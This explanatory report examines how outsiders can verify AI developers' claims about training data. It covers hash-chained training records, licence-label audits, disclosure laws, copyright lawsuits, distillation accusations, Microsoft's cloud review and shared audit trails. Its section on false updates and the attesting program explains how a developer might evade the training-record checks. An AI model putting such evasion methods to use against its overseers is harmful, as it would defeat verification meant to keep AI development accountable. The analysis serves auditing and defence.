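In step 3, the developer commits to the result before learning whether the program will check it, so it cannot behave honestly only when it is being checked. Because each record contains the hash of the one before, changing an old record would break every later link. Secret training between two updates would also show, because the weights at the start of one update must match those at the end of the previous one.

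Computing an ordinary hash of billions of weights at every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers and hash the smaller result. Most changes to the weights alter this result. A cheat can leave it unchanged only by altering many weights within a row of the table in a coordinated way, so a random check of individual weights is more likely to find the change.

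The checker reads the chain, verifies the signatures and the random draws, and confirms that the released model's fingerprint appears in the record. This doesn't require a large computer, because the repeated updates have already run on the developer's own chips. This removes one of the main obstacles in Choi and colleagues' method, and the developer can keep its training procedure private.

### Looking for a passage in the record

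A checker can search the record for a particular text. Besides the secure hash of each batch, the attesting program stores a quick hash of every sequence of consecutive tokens of a fixed length. If an insurer's letter contains such a sequence, the checker can hash it and look for a match. A match means the text was in a declared batch. If the record is complete and accurate and contains no match, the developer did not train on that passage during the training run. Liu and Sharma call these inclusion and exclusion queries, and the insurers need the exclusion query.

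Changing one word in a long letter would not hide it, since the runs on either side would still match. A full paraphrase would go undetected because its hashes would all be different. This is a serious gap for the insurers, because a reworded letter can still contain a client's diagnosis. The record also cannot contain text that the developer fed to the model in place of the declared batch. The random replays are meant to catch such swaps.

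Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, which they split across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, Larch's 60-day run would take up to 71 days, though nobody has tried the system on 12,000 chips. On the 100-million-parameter model, the system almost always detected random changes to the weights. They also tried to alter that model's behaviour without disturbing the fingerprint, but could not do so to any meaningful degree without damaging its performance on ordinary text.

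The system does not need the whole dataset in advance, so it should suit reinforcement learning better than a committed seed does. It could record a model's attempts as they become training data. But the tests covered ordinary training on text, and the record alone would not show how the attempts were produced or who scored them.

### How many false updates can escape?

In the tests, the attesting program repeated 1% of updates. If Alder falsified 300 updates, and a replay always exposes a false one, the chance that all of them escape is

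0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The result depends heavily on how many updates are false:

| False updates | All escape if 1% are replayed | All escape if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically never |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically never |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of false data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model, but they spread that data evenly through the run, and a developer could concentrate it in a few updates. In the OLMo training that Banaei and colleagues repeated, each update used about 2.1 million tokens, so ten thousand secret transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would fit into five updates. If the program repeated 1% of all updates, it would miss all five 95% of the time. To catch at least one of them 95% of the time, it would have to repeat about 45% of all updates, which would take a lot of compute.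 The system is therefore much better at showing that most of a declared dataset is genuine than at ruling out one small extra file.

The calculation also overstates the chance of detecting some changes to the weights. If a change leaves both the fingerprint and the optimiser state intact, a replay can catch it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change affects a tenth of the weights, the chance of catching it in any one update falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 300 such updates would all go undetected 74% of the time. The researchers' attempts to evade the fingerprint suggest that useful changes of this kind are hard to make, but their proof does not rule them out.

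### Who controls the attesting program?

Everything in the record depends on the attesting program, which runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can change its own training code, data, memory and storage, but cannot forge the attesting program's behaviour, copy out its code or modify it without breaking the record. In the version they tested, they protected the program with obfuscation, which scrambles it to hide its keys and workings. Their mathematical proof assumes a stronger cryptographic link, which they left out of that version to keep the system fast. Part of the program also shares its software environment with the developer's code, and they call their protection against interference there a best effort.

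These assumptions are reasonable for a public ranking of research models, where the reward for cheating is a higher rank. They are harder to accept for a company that could lose a lawsuit or a large customer, and that could pay specialists to spend months reverse-engineering the program. Running the attesting program inside a secure chip would make this harder, but the checker would then also have to trust the chip's maker.

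Two other ways to evade the record are easier to prevent. A developer could hide data inside the training code, so the system measures the code's size and a checker can reject suspiciously large programs. A developer could also abandon runs until one happened to escape detection by the replays. To stop this, the attesting program generates a fresh random number for each run, and the checker allows one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

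The starting weights are a larger problem. Liu and Sharma leave the checker to examine them, because many legitimate projects begin from an existing model. If Birch trained a model on the insurers' text and Alder built Larch from that model, Alder's record could be complete and accurate from its first update and still omit the training on that text. An auditor would also need a record for Birch's model and for any model Birch had started from.

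### Identical bytes, different histories

If the records go back to random starting weights and every replay succeeds, the auditor has good evidence of which bytes went into Larch. But the hashes cannot show where Alder got those bytes or whether it was allowed to use them, because a stolen copy of a transcript has the same hash as a licensed one.

Adding more information to the commitment helps only if the information is true. Akgül and colleagues' system can bind a licence to each source, which stops Alder from substituting a different licence later, but it would bind a forged licence just as securely. The researchers acknowledge that proof of training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

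Secure hardware can also record where a program got a file. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain that such a system can confirm that data came from a particular website, but not that the data is correct. Likewise, Alder could prove that it downloaded the transcripts from its vendor's server. To show that the call-centre company agreed to the sale and that its callers gave any consent, Alder would need contracts and records that it does not hold.

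## Can training data be traced back through the vendors that supplied it?

Firms further up the supply chain hold most of the contracts and records that Alder lacks. Some of the information may have disappeared before the data reached Alder, even if every firm acted honestly.

Suppose a nurse answers a medical question on a public forum, and the answer ends up in a set of "expert-reviewed questions and answers" that a data vendor sells to Alder.

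| Who handles the answer | What they do with it | What a later buyer may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Publishes it under a user agreement | That the nurse deleted it a year later |
| Scraper, which copies web pages automatically | Copies the text | That the forum's terms forbade copying |
| Aggregator | Merges forty datasets and removes duplicates | The web address and the licence of each original dataset |
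| Labelling firm | Pays workers to correct and rank answers | Which words came from the nurse, a worker or a chatbot |
| Data vendor | Sells the set under a new name | Who the scraper and the aggregator were |
| Alder | Filters the set and mixes it with others | Which vendor supplied a given passage |

Routine removal of duplicates can erase the record of where a text came from. If an aggregator has a licensed copy and a scraped copy of the same text, it keeps only one copy and that copy's record. An auditor may later find a licence for text that the aggregator first obtained by scraping, or no licence for text that it paid for.

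Records of consent are easy to lose because firms usually store them apart from the text. Many websites publish a robots.txt file that asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all pages, but a copied page does not contain that request. In December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, ruled that ignoring the request does not breach the US ban on getting around technical locks on copyrighted work (Sookman, 2025).

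### What a signed record proves

A provenance record describes a dataset's origin, collection date and licence, and how each firm changed it. A signed manifest adds a hash of every file and the digital signature of the firm responsible. If each firm in the chain adds a signed entry, an auditor can see who made each statement and whether anybody has altered it since.

Signed statements can still be false. If the scraper's entry falsely claims that the forum gave permission, the aggregator, labelling firm and vendor can all add accurate entries on top of it. A firm could also discard the old manifest and start a new one with itself as the source, and the text would look the same.

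A signed false statement is still useful to an auditor because the firm that signed it cannot easily deny making it. But somebody has to compare the first entry with evidence from outside the manifest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

### Licence labels that change on the way

Researchers have tested how reliable dataset labels are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Whoever uploads a dataset chooses its licence label, which may differ from the licence the creator chose.

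*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an early audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections to their sources, with guidance from legal and AI experts. It compared the licences it found with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had an error rate above 50%. Some errors made a dataset look free for more uses than its creator had allowed.

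In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences further, from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that use those models. Of the 232,270 chains they traced, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. The creator of an unlicensed dataset normally keeps all rights, but 88.8% of the chains that began with such a dataset led to a model with a licence. For example, 1,656 applications use the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose declared licence permits almost any use. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

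Licences with conditions rarely reached the end of a chain. Of 15,678 chains that began with a "share-alike" licence, which requires derived works to keep its terms, 4.7% ended with an application under a share-alike licence. Of the chains that began with a permissive licence, which imposes few conditions, 95.1% ended with an application under a permissive licence.

That comparison probably overstates the problem, because an application's licence normally covers its own code. Downloading a model when the application runs does not put the model under that licence. The step from dataset to model is more informative, and 65.4% of licences stayed in the same category at that step. A changed label also doesn't prove a legal breach, since it is often unclear whether a model has to carry its dataset's licence. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the audit could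 not include the rest.

The most reused 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. Establishing the rights to a few popular datasets would therefore help auditors resolve many of these cases.

Even when a licence label is correct, an auditor may have nobody to contact if the copyright notice is missing. The notice usually names the copyright holder, who could tell the auditor whether the licence is genuine. Common permissive licences require people to pass these notices on, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 28% of models trained on datasets with complete notices preserved them.

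These audits were possible because anyone can download the datasets. Commercial vendors publish neither their files nor their contracts, so outsiders can't measure whether their labels are better or worse.

### What disclosure laws let outsiders check

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025 and has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners.

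| Statement | Law | What an outsider could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Names of large public datasets | EU | The datasets themselves |
| Most heavily scraped websites | EU | Those websites' visitor logs |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Both | Sellers' contracts, which are usually private |
| Amount of data | Both, in broad ranges | The developer's own records |
| Use of synthetic data | Both; the EU also asks which models generated it | Usage logs at the company that runs the other model |

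The website list is the easiest part to test, because it can be checked against the websites' own logs, which the developer does not control. The EU template requires developers to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of scraped content, and small companies can list fewer. The nurse's forum could easily be left off the list. Even a listed forum's logs might show no visits from Alder, because Alder could have bought the pages from a scraper.

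The ranges for size are too wide to be very useful. In the EU template, the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

Developers can disclose almost nothing about their vendors. When they fill in the template, they need to identify private datasets from third parties only if the datasets are publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. Alder could therefore describe its transcripts as "customer-service conversations obtained from a third party" without naming the vendor or the call-centre company. Neither law requires the vendor to publish anything itself.

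If the vendor has misled Alder, Alder's summary will also be wrong. Regulators can fine a developer for omitting the summary, but finding a false entry requires access to files and contracts. In the United States, outsiders have mostly obtained that access by suing.

### Books that Anthropic bought and books it pirated

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that a lot can depend on where a text came from, even when nobody could determine that from the text itself. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It also bought and scanned printed books, and some titles came from both sources, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025. Engineers then assembled training datasets from the combined library, according to the Authors Guild.

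Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Buying a book later did not excuse an earlier pirated download, although it might have affected the damages. An auditor who saw only a clean scan and a receipt could have concluded that Anthropic had acquired the book properly.

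Anthropic settled the copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. It will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). The settlement covers far fewer books than the roughly seven million pirated copies, partly because it includes only books with a timely US copyright registration. The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (its headline is in Singapore dollars) reports that the authors' lawyers received more than $101 million in fees. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

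Books3 is a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. Jewitt and colleagues point out that it circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, although the books' authors had granted no such rights. Anyone who relied on that label would have been misled. Danish rights holders forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, after developers had trained models on it.

### Searching OpenAI's files

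The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the case is now before Judge Stein along with a dozen similar ones. OpenAI defends training on news articles as fair use, so the parties argue mostly about how much it copied, how it got the articles and what harm this did.

The training data was hard to inspect even with access. In 2024 OpenAI let the publishers' experts search it on machines that OpenAI controlled. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

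By July 2026 the publishers had asked Stein to sanction OpenAI, alleging that for two years it had misrepresented its ability to find copyrighted content in its datasets and chat logs. They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was protecting its users' privacy, according to KIRO 7's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. An auditor who has to ask the company to run each search could face the same dispute.

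*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI opposed sanctions that could prevent it from relying on a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in that sample, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026). This is about one in 830,000 chats. The figure comes from one side's expert, and the full brief is under seal. The figure also measures how often ChatGPT repeats articles to users, which is a poor guide to how many articles OpenAI trained it on.

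The Times' brief quotes internal OpenAI messages that revealed what a search of the dataset could not. In them, a researcher told the company's president, Greg Brockman, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall", and Brockman replied "ah nice". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* notes that the underlying documents remain sealed or redacted, so readers have only the excerpts the Times' lawyers selected.

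The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity, which answers questions using web searches. Few publishers could afford that. Nearly three years after the OpenAI suit began, Stein has yet to decide whether the training was fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked for a ruling without a trial in September 2026, and that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November.

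### A marked post on Reddit

Reddit's suit against Perplexity concerns data that allegedly passed through two intermediaries. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Perplexity had no licence, so it obtained the posts from Google's search results with the help of scraping companies. Reddit also sued three of those companies: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

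As a test, Reddit published a post that only Google's search engine could read. Within hours, Perplexity's service was producing the post's contents. This is strong evidence that the text came through Google, but it doesn't identify the company that copied it. The test worked quickly because Perplexity looks up web pages when it answers a question. If a developer had put the post into a training set instead, Reddit might have had to wait months for the model's release, and the model might never have repeated a post it was trained on only once.

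Reddit then used a subpoena, a legal demand for records, to get counts from Google, which was not a party to the suit. According to these counts, the three scraping companies made about 3.1 billion automated visits to search results pages containing Reddit material in the first 13 days of July 2025, including 1.8 billion by SerpApi. Reddit could not have seen these visits in its own logs, because the companies were visiting Google. The subpoena gave Reddit the kind of access to records that an audit right across intermediaries would provide, but Reddit had to sue first.

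The defendants dispute the legal claims. SerpApi argues in a press release that it read public search results and that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the posts (SerpApi, 2026). Perplexity argued that it could not be liable for "merely buying scraped data", in Bloomberg Law's words (*Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026).

In July 2026 the court let most of the case proceed. It found that Google's defences against bots could count as a technical lock even though people can read the same pages, which distinguishes them from a robots.txt file. The court also found it plausible that Perplexity itself broke the lock, because it allegedly set the search terms and ran the queries (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). A developer that bought a finished dataset from a vendor would have a better defence, which gives developers a reason to leave the collecting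 to others.

The court decided only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The case was still active in November, when Perplexity stopped trying to hire a law firm that had represented Reddit, as Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports.

### When the source is another model

Distillation leaves an auditor even less to trace than scraping does. A scraped post exists on the web, where its owner can recognise it, but a model writes a new answer to each request. Once saved as text, that answer can pass as the work of a nurse or a programmer.

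In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Much of the traffic came through resellers and proxy services that hid who was sending it.

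The advisory identifies the companies and models but publishes no logs that an outsider could check, and some of its details are hard to reconcile. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had released it for anyone to download under a permissive licence. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but both are reasons to want the evidence behind it.

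China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, according to a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the ministry also claimed the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Distillation is not in itself illegal, but it can break the terms on which a company sells access to its model.

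People also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the practice had spread from research into industry, but notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

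The agencies say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a leading model's output in 2025, 10 billion tokens would add only $150,000, or less than 3%. The larger saving would be the research DeepSeek did not have to do, which is much harder to price.

A small amount of distilled text is also hard to find. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be 0.07% of the total. If an auditor drew 1,000 passages of equal length at random, the sample would contain no distilled text about half the time. The auditor would have a better chance with the data used in the final stages of training, where developers use smaller sets of worked answers. They would still have to recognise which text a model had written.

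For now, the company that runs the source model has the best chance of noticing distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the advisory, such as accounts that never go idle, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. An honest customer that runs coding agents day and night could trigger some of these signs. The agencies suggest altering the answers to suspected accounts, which could leave that customer with worse software and no explanation.

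Because the requests are spread over several routes, the agencies also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see. Like Seferis and Fist's plan to add up a customer's compute across providers, this requires a way to tell that different accounts belong to one customer. Even then, the logs would show only that somebody received the answers. To prove that the answers were used for training, an auditor would have to match stored answers with the developer's files, and an American auditor has no right to open DeepSeek's files.

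### What an auditor could ask a vendor for

An auditor is much more likely to trace the data if the vendor's contract allows inspection. Suppose the vendor has sold Alder 3 million transcripts but its purchase invoices cover only 2.2 million. The vendor then has to explain where it got the other 800,000. Counting the vendor's files would not reveal this gap, but comparing sales with invoices does, because each transcript should have a matching purchase. The auditor also needs to confirm the invoices with the call-centre company, which could have sold the vendor different files.

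Collection logs record when a scraper visited a page, which address it used and whether the site tried to block it. A vendor could edit its own logs, so they are most useful when the auditor can compare them with the website's, as Reddit did with Google's. A separate firm often does the scraping, and the vendor would need a flow-down clause to get the right to inspect that firm.

Worker records can expose model-generated text that a vendor sells as human writing. If a labelling firm paid 200 people for 30 days and each could write 20 careful answers a day, they could have written about 120,000 answers. A vendor that sold 500,000 answers from that project would have to explain who or what wrote the rest. These records help less when the workers use chatbots. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers on one paid summarising task had used a language model.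 They relied partly on keystrokes, which a labelling firm could also record.

An honest vendor could pass such text on without knowing it, and Alder would then unknowingly leave the chatbot out of its EU summary.

Planted test items can reveal a route that is missing from the paperwork. The call-centre company could add a different invented conversation to each buyer's copy of the data. If the conversation planted in a rival vendor's copy turned up in Alder's files, the auditor would know that Alder's data had come through that rival, directly or through another firm. Failing to find a planted conversation proves little, because filtering or rewriting can remove it. The company also has to keep the list of planted conversations secret from its buyers.

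None of these records shows whether the callers agreed to the use of their words. To find out, the auditor has to listen to a sample of the original recordings at the call-centre company. If 3% of the calls lacked a consent notice, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would also have to judge whether "training" in a notice meant training staff or training a model.

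## Can promises be checked once models and data reach deployers?

Alder can get data from Larch's users as well as from vendors. Once Larch is on sale, insurers' staff type their clients' details into the software firm's tool every day, and that text could help train Larch's successor. The software firm promises the insurers that nobody will train on it. It also promises Alder that it will not use Larch for certain purposes. The insurers and Alder are each relying on a promise about computers they do not control.

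### Models going out, user data coming back

A deployer can call a model on the developer's servers or through a cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where a cloud provider offers many developers' models under its own contract. A reseller may open one account with the developer or the cloud provider and share it among its customers. Some deployers run a copy of the model on their own servers, and some hire a fine-tuning firm to train that copy further on their examples.

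User data can travel back along the same routes. Many hosts keep requests for a few weeks to look for misuse. Users also send text back when they rate an answer or attach a conversation to a complaint. Some consumer terms allow training on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out.

What each firm can log depends mostly on where the model runs:

| Record | Developer's servers | Cloud marketplace | Deployer's servers |
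|---|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | Developer and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Amount of use | Developer and deployer | Host and deployer; totals for the developer | Deployer |
| Which employee made a request | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Changes to the model | Developer | Developer and host | Deployer |

Amazon says that under Bedrock's usual arrangement, the model runs in an account the developer cannot enter, and the developer does not receive customers' requests. If the software firm bought Larch this way, Alder could truthfully say that it had never held the insurers' text, and this claim would be easier to believe. But Alder would also have no way to notice a customer breaking its rules on use. Other marketplace listings forward requests to the developer, so a deployer has to find out which arrangement it has bought.

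When a reseller sits between Alder and the customer, Alder may hold the text but see only the reseller's name. If a fine-tuning firm trained a copy of Larch on the insurers' letters and reused that copy for other clients, Alder's statement that it does not train on customer data would still be true.

### What Microsoft could examine

A host that suspects a customer has the most evidence to check, because it has the bills, the contracts and the machines. Microsoft was in this position in 2025, when employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza.

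In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites the Guardian's figure of 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On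 15 August the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees that the reviewers were using the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Nobody opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to access customers' content in this type of investigation.

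Storage bills show how much data a customer keeps but very little about what the data is. For example, 8,000 terabytes could hold about 280 million hours of phone calls at ordinary quality or 4 million hours of high-definition video, and the bill would be the same. Emails between Microsoft's engineers and the customer could reveal more about the data's purpose if anyone had mentioned it.

On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, gives the same factual findings and reports that the company also gave the ministry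 a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

Microsoft could therefore decide whom to serve from business records alone, but those records did not publicly establish that the files contained intercepted calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the final report because nobody examined the data itself.

The second review also depended on people outside Microsoft. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The first review had found nothing wrong, and the second began only after the newspaper identified the unit, data and country to examine. An auditor limited to business records would have the same difficulty finding violations by a customer nobody had complained about.

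Some of Microsoft's follow-up steps address this dependence on insiders. It has added an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns and is strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also mentions a review of how Microsoft oversees security clearances in some countries. Clearances matter because an employee who learns what a customer is doing may be legally barred from telling the company.

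### Eight days in August

Much of the data had probably gone by the time Microsoft disabled the storage. The Guardian reported that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after its first report, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources said the data might be moving to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded. Berger cites Israeli reports in which military officials said the unit had backed up the data and lost no operational capability.

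In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft in the EU. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) says whistleblowers supplied screenshots of internal systems as evidence. According to the complaint, the transfer to Israel began on 7 August, and Microsoft made it possible by raising the ministry's storage quotas. The council says the transfer was already complete when Microsoft opened its investigation on 15 August.

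Microsoft replied that customers own their data, and that the transfer was the customer's choice and "in no way impeded" the investigation. That may be true if the investigation never intended to open the files, but the transfer would have hindered a regulator with the power to open them, because they were no longer in Europe. The regulator said in December that it was assessing the complaint.

Moving 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a week, so anyone wanting to preserve the files would have had to act within days. Microsoft's network logs could still show how much data left and where it went. An auditor would need access to the new host's records to learn what happened next.

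### "We do not train on your data"

The insurers are in a similar position to a regulator looking at Microsoft from outside, except that they know what the data contains and want to know how it was used. The usual evidence is a contract term, which records the promise and supports a claim for damages if the promise is false. Data protection law may add a right to inspect. But the term itself doesn't show what Alder did with the data.

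The wording also leaves room to relabel the model or the data. "We do not use your data to train our foundation models" permits Alder to train a separate misuse filter on the insurers' text. Alder might instead have Larch write 10,000 invented claims letters in the style of the real ones, train on those, and describe them as synthetic data. An insurer that objects to either practice needs a term covering any model and any data derived from its text.

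Many providers also offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the provider's controls. In a "type 2" report, the auditors test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. They might check that only twelve engineers could open the storage holding customers' text and that a manager had approved each of them. This verifies part of what the promise depends on, but the access controls would still have worked as the report described if one of the twelve had copied the text into a training set.

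Evidence of deletion is usually a log entry or a signed certificate, which records someone's claim to have deleted a file. Encryption can make the evidence stronger. If the insurer holds the only key to its stored text and withdraws that key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. But Larch needs the decrypted text to answer a question, and any decrypted copy made at that moment stays readable after the key is withdrawn.

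A company can keep up a false deletion promise for years. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2021 that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts but had kept the photos indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had built with them, since deleting a photo does not remove what a model has learned from it.

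A court order can also prevent an honest provider from keeping its promise. In May 2025, the court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to preserve new logs until September. The order did not apply to business customers whose contracts ruled out storage, because there were no logs to preserve.

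An insurer can run one test without anyone's permission. Its staff could type in an invented client with a random policy number and later check whether Larch's successor assigns that number an unusually high probability. As with planted conversations in a vendor's data, only a positive result would prove much.

### Software that outsiders can inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, goes further than any of these. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, on servers that Apple designed to keep nothing once they have answered. Outsiders can check much of this design:

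1. Apple enters a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that allows additions but no changes. It also publishes the software for researchers to examine.
2. Each server uses hardware attestation to show which software it is running.
3. The iPhone checks that this software appears in the log. Only then does it encrypt the request, in a form that only the approved servers can read.
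4. The server answers and discards the request. Its software has no general-purpose logging and gives Apple's engineers no way to log in and look around.

Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address. This makes it hard to steer a particular user's requests to a tampered server.

If the design works, no copy of the request survives for anyone to train on. This verifies more than the promise requires, and the check happens before the user sends anything, whereas a log or certificate comes afterwards. Users still have to trust Apple's chips and the keys inside them. They also rely on researchers to find any flaws in a large body of software, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious ones. Google and Meta have since announced similar systems.

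To work for the insurers, such a design would have to cover every firm that handles readable text. If Alder ran Larch on inspectable servers but the software firm kept its own copy of each request, the check would apply only to Alder. The design also conflicts with other kinds of monitoring. A host that keeps nothing cannot search a month of requests for signs of distillation or misuse, so it can detect these only while a request is running.

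### A shared audit trail

Firms that keep records could at least link them, which is the aim of *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions it had and who had approved them. That information is often scattered across emails, settings files and several engineering tools.

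In this design, software at each stage reports events such as "training started" or "model deployed" in a common format with shared identifiers. People use the same record to log approvals, rule waivers with the reason for each, and signed statements about matters such as licences. A chain of hashes protects old entries from changes, as in Training Witnesses.

Firms would not have to show each other their full logs. A developer could publish a signed pointer giving the location of an entry in its private log and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and a file's hash. The deployer's log would refer to the pointer. An auditor could check that the two records match and ask to see the entry itself only if there were a reason.

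Suppose the software firm's log shows 40,000 requests to Larch in March, and Alder's log shows that it received 40,000 and deleted 39,200 after 30 days. Alder then has to explain the other 800, which its staff may have kept for a misuse investigation. Without comparable logs, the insurers would not know that those 800 requests needed explaining.

The chain protects entries only after somebody has written them. If an engineer copied the 40,000 requests into a training folder and no software reported the copying, both logs would still balance. The statement "we did not train on this data" could also be an entry in the trail, but it would be only as reliable as the person who signed it.

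A firm that controls its whole log could rewrite it from the beginning and calculate new hashes, or delete the most recent entries. Ojewale and colleagues' small open-source library has this weakness because it links its entries by hash but keeps them in an ordinary file. They suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service, or having a neutral party run the log. Sending the latest hash to the insurers every night would also work, because a rewritten log would no longer match it.

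### When a vendor can refuse

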